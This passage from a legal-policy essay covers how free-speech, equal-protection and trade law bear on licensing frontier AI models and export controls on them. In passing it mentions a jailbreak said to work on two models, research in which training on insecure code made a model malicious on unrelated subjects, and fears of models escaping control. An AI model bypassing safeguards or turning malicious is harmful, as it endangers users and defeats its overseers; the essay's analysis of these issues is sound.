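The Ninth Circuit did not go that far. In a footnote, the judges "express no opinion" on object code, because Snuffle contained none and nobody had submitted evidence about how cryptographers use it. A researcher who publishes weights could supply that kind of evidence. Other scientists use weights to study how a model represents ideas, to test claims about its training, and to modify the model and see what changes. A paper without the weights leaves out material they need for this work, somewhat as a paper on an experiment would if it omitted the data.

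The objection that nobody can read weights directly is also weak, because nobody can read the grooves of a record or the numbers in a music file either, and both plainly carry protected expression. But a record contains a performance that somebody chose, while weights can produce an enormous number of texts that nobody has chosen yet. A developer could answer that it chose the model's tone, its values and what it refuses to discuss. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether this would still hold if the company left those choices to an AI.

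Courts will probably give model weights some First Amendment protection, at least when researchers publish them for study, but follow *Junger* and also consider what the weights do. The government would have a strong case for restricting a model that can hack into power stations, but a weak one for restricting a model that merely writes well. On this view, whether weights are speech matters less than whether the government has evidence of danger and a fair procedure.

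### Whether a model's output is speech

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it, but not to give the model rights of its own. A person who hands out a political leaflet is speaking even if they had a model draft it. Readers may also have a right to receive the text. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post, although the foreign governments that produced it had no First Amendment rights.

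Two trial court rulings from 2025 roughly fit this distinction. In May, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let a mother sue Character.AI, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used heavily before he killed himself. The company argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway let it raise that right on their behalf but was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the output was speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court considered the question. In August 2025, a judge in Sacramento struck down a California law against deceptive AI-altered election material. The man who challenged the law had chosen and published his own message, a parody of Kamala Harris with an imitation of her voice.

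The 2026 rulings on Anthropic's Pentagon designations do not settle this, because the retaliation claim concerned the company's own statements rather than Claude's output.

If output is speech, a regulator's tests could also conflict with free speech protections. A law that restricts speech because of its subject must normally pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary. A content-neutral law faces an easier test. Mark and Scher argue that safety tests mostly target dangerous conduct. They contrast a filter on bioweapon instructions with the refusal of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. But they accept that testing a model by its answers may well count as regulating content.

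They think a narrow test could survive even then, because of *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. The case helps a regulator that wants to keep a model from giving weapons instructions, but helps much less if the concern is a vague fear that a model might someday escape control. It also concerned a statutory ban, not a licence that officials could refuse.

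### Selling access and publishing weights

Mark and Scher treat licensing hosted access as the same kind of prior restraint as licensing the publication of weights. The speech claim seems weaker for hosted access, since the developer is selling a service and keeps the model to itself. The government could compare the licence to the bookshop licence in Littleton. Cutting off only foreign customers would still raise a speech problem. Fletcher held that export rules burden an American speaker who loses a foreign audience, whatever rights the foreigners have. If Claude's answers are partly Anthropic's speech, the June order restricted that speech too.

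A hosted service also gives the government milder options. The developer can filter requests, limit heavy use, close suspicious accounts, and switch the model off if something goes wrong. A judge would ask why none of these was enough. Because the developer can still take these steps after release, the government has less need to act beforehand.

None of these options remains once a developer has published the weights, so the government has its strongest reason to require approval before publication. The case against requiring approval is strongest here too, because the rule against prior restraint was designed to protect publication, and a refusal stops researchers from sharing their work at all. The export rules also normally exempt published software.

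The closest case is probably *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). A federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, even though courts normally allow such an order only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the order. A lawsuit over publishing a model's weights could end the same way if someone leaks them first.

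### Safeguards worth writing into a statute

Mark and Scher sensibly advise legislators to assume strong free speech protection, because a licensing law that loses in court after two years would leave the regulator with no licensing powers. Congress could instead wait for the courts to decide whether *Freedman* applies to models, and they may well decide that it does not. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a content-neutral permit system does not need *Freedman*'s special procedures, though it still needs adequate standards and court review.

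The most useful safeguard would be to make the regulator go to court. Suppose a developer plans to publish a model's weights on September 1 and submits them on July 1. The regulator would have until July 31 to approve the release or file a case, and a judge would have until the end of August to decide. If the regulator did nothing, the developer could publish. This default is risky when nobody can undo the release, but the regulator could keep it from taking effect by filing a case on time. In *Freedman*, the Supreme Court suggested a similar process for films, in which exhibitors would submit them early enough for a court to rule before opening night. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would fall well short of this, since the developer would have to sue and the court would have no deadline for its ruling.

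The law should also list the dangerous abilities that justify a refusal, and forbid the regulator to consider the political views of a developer or those expressed in its model's output. That would address much of Loesel's fear that officials will use approval to control models' output. A safety requirement might still change lawful answers unintentionally. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code also made its answers malicious on unrelated subjects.

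Research papers and ordinary source code should need no licence. The January 2000 rule is a reasonable precedent, but even a duty to notify can become a burden. Bernstein's lawyers complained that researchers had to notify both Commerce and the National Security Agency when they published code online, but not when they printed it. The government's lawyer eventually told the court that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm.

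## Equal treatment of companies and countries

A licensing law can respect free speech and still let officials favour one company over another. Two such complaints arose in 2026, one about the government's lack of published criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get new models early, and the other about the Commerce Department's decision to restrict Anthropic's models but not competing models that could reportedly do the same things. American law gives a company little protection in either case. Countries that the United States treats worse than others have clearer rights under world trade law, but there is no working appeals court to enforce them.

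### Who gets a model early

Until this summer, developers chose their own early users. Anthropic gave Mythos to members of its Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar group called Daybreak for its cybersecurity model. Both companies often included major business customers, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*. But OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. Only customers approved by the administration could use it, according to O'Brien (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. One of CNBC's sources said it would also put the White House in charge of which companies could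 use new models.

The purpose of choosing partners under Executive Order 14409, as quoted in Scientific American, is to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen cybersecurity. That is enough to prefer an electricity company to an advertising agency, but it does not help an official choose between two banks. Being chosen also has commercial value. A bank with early access can repair its software before its competitors, and a security company can sell a service its competitors can't offer yet. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership may be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America".

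Applicants who don't know the criteria have to rely on contacts. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* reports that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to engage "proactively" with the agencies to improve their chances. The advice is sensible, but a large bank is much more likely to follow it than a regional hospital. The Center for American Progress describes a worse hypothetical, in which a president holds back one developer's model and clears the model of a competitor in which his family has invested. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders cannot check while the criteria are secret.

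The government has good reason to keep the group small, because each additional partner is another place where an attacker could steal access to the model. It may also have reason to keep partners' names secret, since attackers could use a public list to choose targets. Neither reason justifies keeping the selection criteria secret. Officials could announce, for example, that they consider how many people depend on an applicant's systems, how quickly it can repair flaws, and how well it controls who uses the model.

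Gold reported that the administration generally left small and open-source AI companies out of its discussions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs". The complaint is fair, though the framework also exempts open models, which Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett describe as lower-cost in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (2026). So some of the companies left out of the discussions also avoid review, but they still can't tell what would happen if they released a closed model.

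### Why Anthropic and not its competitors

The day after the June order, an unnamed official said the White House would not extend the controls to other companies, because Anthropic had refused to fix the flaws in its models (GMT8 Press' *The US government has no intention of expanding export controls against Anthropic*). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that the same jailbreak worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that a control really based on national security would apply consistently across the industry.

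Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* distinguishes two approaches to restricting AI models. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do more than other tools already allow. Under a capability-based approach, they restrict any model with a sensitive ability, even if other tools offer the same ability. If GPT-5.5 gave attackers the same help as the jailbroken Fable 5, Commerce had little reason to restrict Fable 5 under the first approach and should have restricted both models under the second.

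Anthropic's alleged refusal could still justify the difference. A developer that repairs a jailbreak within a day creates less risk than one that leaves it open, even if their models are equally capable. But this justification requires that officials also asked OpenAI to fix the same flaw, and nothing public shows that they did. Rozenshtein also notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Hegseth did not issue the order, so his reaction is little evidence of Commerce's reasons, but it helps explain why people suspected a grudge. Just Security suggests that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat, how a developer could remove it, and whether other models were likely to have the same weakness.

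### Equal protection for a single company

The U.S. Constitution guarantees equal protection of the laws. Most equal protection cases involve groups defined by traits such as race or sex, but one person can also bring a claim as a "class of one". The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000). Grace Olech and her husband asked their village in Illinois to connect their house to the water supply. The village demanded a 33-foot strip of their land for access, although it asked other owners for only 15 feet. It gave in after three months, but Olech still sued, claiming the village was punishing her for an earlier lawsuit she had won.

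The Court let Olech's case proceed. Under the majority's rule, a person has a claim if officials intentionally treated them differently from others in a similar situation without a rational basis, even if there is no proof of ill will. Justice Stephen Breyer worried that this rule would turn every mistaken planning decision into a constitutional case, and he agreed with the result only because Olech had also alleged ill will.

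Eight years later, the Court limited class-of-one claims in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), holding that public employees cannot bring them against their employers. Chief Justice John Roberts explained that Olech's case had a clear standard, 15 feet, that a court could use to assess how the village treated her. Other decisions depend on individual judgment, such as a police officer's choice to stop one of many speeding drivers on a busy road. That driver has no class-of-one claim just because the others weren't stopped.

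Roberts distinguished employment from regulation and licensing, so a developer could probably still bring a class-of-one claim over a model licence, but it would be hard to win. Anthropic would have had to show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were alike in every relevant way and that the government had no rational reason to treat them differently. A judge would probably accept Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix the jailbreak as a rational reason, unless the company could prove that it never refused.

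A company refused trusted partner status would have an even weaker case, because the partner programme has no published equivalent of the 15-foot rule. Perversely, officials who publish no criteria are harder to sue for unequal treatment than officials who publish some and depart from them. If Congress wants companies to be able to use this right, it must first require officials to publish their criteria.

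The Administrative Procedure Act is more useful. In *Westar Energy v. FERC* (2007), the D.C. Circuit called treating like cases alike a fundamental norm of administrative procedure. An agency that makes an exception for one company must make it for similar companies or point to a relevant difference. A company denied the exception only has to prove that the agency failed to explain itself, not that the agency was irrational. But Congress exempted export controls from this kind of review, so the rule would not have helped Anthropic in June.

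### Laws that punish a named company

The Constitution also forbids Congress from passing a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without a trial. The closest modern case involves Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to begin removing Kaspersky's antivirus software because the Russian government might use it to get into their computers. The department gave the company about two months to respond before making a final decision. Congress then banned Kaspersky's software by name from all federal agencies.

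Kaspersky sued and lost in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (D.C. Circuit, 2018). A law is a bill of attainder only if it singles someone out and punishes them. The government conceded that this law singled out Kaspersky, so the remaining question was whether it punished the company. Judges consider the historical meaning of punishment, evidence that Congress intended to punish, and, most importantly, whether the burden is so disproportionate to the law's stated purpose that the purpose must be a pretence. The court agreed with the trial judge that Kaspersky had not plausibly alleged punishment. It also dismissed the company's challenge to the department's order, because cancelling the order would have achieved nothing while the statute remained in force.

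The ban on attainders would not have helped Anthropic in June either, because courts generally apply it to legislatures and not to officials. It matters more as a limit on Congress. A statute that banned Fable 5 by name for every customer would be harder to defend than the Kaspersky law, under which the company lost one customer. The judges listed features that make a law look less like punishment, including procedural safeguards, an expiry date, conditions instead of a ban, and a way for the company to end the burden by fixing the problem. They also look at whether the law burdens "one among equals".

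The constitutional ban on bills of attainder gives companies only narrow protection. The law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok named both companies, yet the D.C. Circuit rejected their bill-of-attainder claim in December 2024. A statute like the FRONTIER Act, which names no company and defines its largest developers by revenue and spending, would be harder to challenge on this ground, even if only a few companies met the definition.

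### The European telecoms rule

European Union telecoms law comes closer to giving companies a right to equal treatment. Under the EU's 2018 telecoms code, a company can usually start running a network without individual permission, and at most has to notify the regulator. The main exception is for radio frequencies, which are scarce because two operators on the same frequency would interfere with each other. When an authority chooses between applicants for frequencies, its criteria must be objective, transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate.

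Under the four conditions, an authority could not choose operators because they seemed trustworthy without saying what that meant, since the choice would not be objective. It could not keep its criteria secret, since the process would not be transparent. It also could not set a different standard for a foreign-owned operator without a relevant reason, or demand more of any applicant than the authority's purpose required. A company that loses can appeal to a body independent of the parties.

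Early access to a frontier model is more like a radio frequency than an ordinary network, because officials want to limit how many partners have it. A statute for models could borrow these conditions with little change. They would make it much harder to exclude a company without being able to give a reason, but would still allow exclusions on security grounds. Several EU countries have kept the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE out of parts of their mobile networks under the same code.

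### How a neutral rule can favour large companies

A rule that treats every applicant identically can still cost small companies a much larger share of their revenue. If each review of a new model costs its developer $5 million in fees, testing and legal work, that is 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $5 billion and 10% for one that brings in $50 million.

Licensing delays also burden new companies more than established ones. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits for approval, but a new company with only one model earns nothing from it until approval. If the new company spends $10 million a month on staff and chips, a three-month review costs it $30 million. It may also have to raise that money from investors who can't be sure the model will be approved.

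Security requirements can also exclude small companies. Requiring developers to own a high-security data centre would shut out most of them. A regulator could instead require developers to protect model weights against theft and let them rent space from a provider that has already passed inspection, which would be almost as safe and far cheaper.

Large companies may not mind these costs. Just Security's essay argues that leading developers have reason to want a partnership with the White House, since it protects their position and lets them influence the rules. I don't think the argument depends on the developers acting in bad faith.

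 A company that officials consult about what is practical will naturally describe what is practical for itself.

Legislators can reduce most of these effects. The EU's telecoms code limits administrative charges to the regulator's costs and lets member states exempt small operators. A regulator of AI models could scale its fees to revenue, do some of the testing at its own expense, and accept a firm deadline. Exempting small developers altogether is riskier, because a small company can build a dangerous model.

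### Same capability and safeguards, same result

Officials can rightly reply that equal treatment makes sense only for equal risks. A model that can break into a power company's network needs stricter rules than one that can't, and a developer with weak filters needs more supervision than one with strong filters. This suggests a workable test. If two models have the same dangerous capabilities and the same safeguards, the regulator should reach the same result for both or explain the difference in writing.

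The regulator would first have to test both models on the same tasks, with the same number of attempts and equally skilled testers. It would also have to allow for chance. Suppose the limit is 10 successful break-ins out of 40 attempts, and one model succeeds 11 times and the other 9. At that success rate, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 4 successes, or 10 percentage points, between two identical models, so the regulator has no good evidence that these two differ. With 400 attempts each, the typical gap falls to about 3 percentage points, and a real difference becomes easier to detect.

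The test would allow Commerce to treat developers differently for reasons such as a failure to repair a known flaw, poor checks on customers, or a much larger number of users. It would not allow different treatment because of a developer's public criticism of the government or the political views in a model's answers. In June, the test would have required Commerce to compare Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 and record whether it had asked both developers for the same repair.

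Officials might reasonably restrict the first model with a new hacking ability, then allow a second model with the same ability six months later, after companies have fixed the worst security flaws. To treat the two developers equally, they would have to lift the restriction on the first model at the same time. They would also need to watch foreign releases. CNBC reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled in mid-July, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. An American restriction based on abilities that only Fable had would have needed review five weeks after the June order.

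Officials could pass the test by restricting everybody. It protects a company from favouritism but not from excessive caution, so a statute would still need a separate limit on how strict a restriction can be.

### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 openly sorted countries into three groups. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes how the rule treated each group.

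| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Canada and Australia | Almost no limits | Companies based there could store them in secure data centres |
| 2 | Most of the world | A cap for each country | Only companies based in Tier 1 could store them, in secure data centres |
| 3 | Countries under an arms embargo, including China and Russia | No exports | No exports |

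The basic cap for a Tier 2 country was 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. That equals about 49,900 H100 chips, at 15,824 units each, or about 22,000 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, at about 36,000 units each. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, and data centres that met strict security standards could get more.

Every Tier 2 country had the same cap, which came to roughly one H100 for every 8 people in Iceland and one for every 29,000 in India. The tiers also divided the European Union, with Germany and France in Tier 1 and Poland and Portugal in Tier 2. A company from a Tier 1 country that wanted to build beyond the caps had to keep 75% of its AI computing power in Tier 1, which would have steered most large data centres towards countries that already had an advantage.

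The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which BIS called "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had argued that it would push countries towards cheap Chinese alternatives. The administration preferred to negotiate with governments one at a time. That week, Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, about ten times the old three-year cap.

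Bargaining is more flexible than tiers, and it can get better security commitments from a country that wants a lot of chips. But a government in Tier 2 at least knew its limit and how to raise it. A country that has to negotiate does not know what the US government will ask for, and a poor country has less to offer. The November 2026 rule partly returns to a published list of countries, but its exemption for American companies lets an American cloud company in Malaysia avoid a requirement that its Japanese competitor faces.

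### What world trade law requires

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization (WTO) administers, covers goods, including chips. Under Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, a country that gives an advantage to exports going to one member must give it to the same goods going to every other member. If an American exporter can ship an H100 chip to France without a licence but needs one to ship it to Malaysia, the United States is, on the face of it, breaking this rule.

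Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) prohibits most export restrictions other than taxes, and it names export licences. In a case about Chinese raw materials, a WTO panel found in 2011 that a licensing system can be an unlawful restriction if officials have open-ended discretion to demand further documents. The United States was one of the countries that brought the case. American chip licences, which depend on officials' judgment about the buyer, would be hard to defend under the same reasoning.

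Article X:3 requires a government to administer its trade rules in a uniform, impartial and reasonable way, and to provide independent tribunals to review official decisions on customs matters. BIS's internal appeal for refused chip licences would not meet the requirement for an independent tribunal, but it is unclear whether an export licence on security grounds counts as a customs matter.

### The security exception

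The United States would answer all of these claims with Article XXI, which lets a country take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances. These include trade in arms, trade in other goods that directly or indirectly supplies a military, and war or another "emergency in international relations".

For decades, the United States argued that each country decides for itself whether the security exception applies. A WTO panel rejected this view in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), after Ukraine complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods from crossing Russian territory to Kazakhstan. The panel held that it could review whether an emergency existed. If one did, the country invoking the exception could largely define its own security interests, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to have at least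 a plausible connection to those interests. Russia won because the panel found that its relations with Ukraine had plainly been an emergency since 2014.

In December 2022, World Trade Organization panels ruled against the tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium that the United States had imposed in 2018. China and three other members had brought the cases. The United States argued that a worldwide glut threatened its metal industry and therefore national defence, but the panels held that the glut was not an emergency in international relations.

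Chip controls on China are easier to defend than steel tariffs. China's military can use the chips directly, so the clause on supplying a military may apply even without an emergency. The military link is weaker for a cap on chip exports to Portugal, where the United States would have to argue that chips might pass through Portugal to China. The 25% payment on H200 sales would also be awkward to defend, because a panel might ask why sales that threaten an essential security interest are allowed once the Treasury gets a share.

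### China's complaint and the missing appeals body

China challenged the October 2022 chip controls at the WTO two months after they began (dispute DS615). The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security. A complaining country can ask for a panel if talks fail within 60 days, but China has apparently not asked for one, and no panel has ruled on the controls.

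A WTO ruling would have little effect because the losing country can appeal, and a ruling under appeal is not binding. The WTO's Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. The United States appealed the steel rulings in January 2023, so they have no legal force. China, the EU and some other members have agreed to settle appeals by arbitration instead, but the United States has not.

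World trade rules are therefore useful mainly as an argument in negotiations. They may matter more to a country that joined the arbitration system. If the EU and China disputed each other's technology controls, for example, either could get a binding decision.

### Hosted models as services

A customer in Toronto who sends prompts to a model in Virginia is buying a service, so the relevant treaty is the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). GATT probably does not apply, because no goods cross the border.

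GATS is designed to help foreign companies sell services, and does much less for foreign customers who want to buy them. Its most-favoured-nation rule requires the United States to treat services and suppliers from one member no worse than those from another. It has no general ban on export restrictions like the one in GATT Article XI. If the United States cut off every Canadian user of a hosted model, Canada would struggle to identify a GATS rule that the United States had broken.

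A foreign supplier might have a better case. Suppose a Canadian company sells American law firms legal software built on an American model, and the United States bars the company from using the model but lets its French competitors use it. The restriction would affect a Canadian service on the American market, and Canada could argue that the United States was favouring French services. The United States would invoke the security exception in GATS, which closely follows the one for goods.

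### Foreign researchers inside American laboratories

Nationality rules also treat coworkers differently. Under the deemed-export rule, BIS normally goes by a foreign employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer born in China who has become a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian, and one with an American green card is not a foreign person. The June order applied to every foreign employee of Anthropic, regardless of country.

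American laboratories depend heavily on foreign staff. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that 38% of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Rozenshtein warns that a lasting control on model weights would make it very hard for American companies to attract the foreign researchers they need, which would threaten the country's lead in AI.

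Immigration status is also a poor measure of risk. Federal law limits each country's share of employment-based green cards, so an Indian engineer may wait more than a decade for one while a French colleague waits a few years. If a laboratory hires both at once, the French engineer may be free of the deemed-export rule years before the Indian engineer, although nobody has found either less trustworthy.

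Employers sometimes make this worse by doing more than the export rules require. Federal law forbids them from rejecting permanent residents and refugees for not being citizens. In 2023, General Motors paid a $365,000 penalty to settle Justice Department claims that its export checks had placed unnecessary demands on permanent residents.

Foreign employees would struggle to challenge a federal nationality rule in court. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on noncitizens in most federal civil service jobs, but largely because the agency that imposed it had no responsibility for foreign affairs. President Gerald Ford then reimposed the ban by executive order. The Commerce Department administers export controls for reasons of security and foreign policy, so a nationality rule it imposed under those controls would probably survive the same challenge.

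Individual vetting would be fairer and probably more effective. Nuclear plants already require anyone who wants to enter a reactor's protected areas without an escort, citizen or not, to pass a background investigation, a criminal record check and a psychological assessment. A laboratory could apply similar checks only to the few employees who can copy a model's weights. BIS already issues deemed-export licences for individual employees, so a statute could build on that system.

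An employee's nationality is still relevant to security. Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the country's intelligence services, which can put pressure on an employee's relatives at home. A background check may not reveal this pressure or how the employee will respond to it. Laboratories can reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve any copying of a model's weights and by recording every access. These precautions also protect against an American employee who takes a bribe, whom a nationality rule would not cover.
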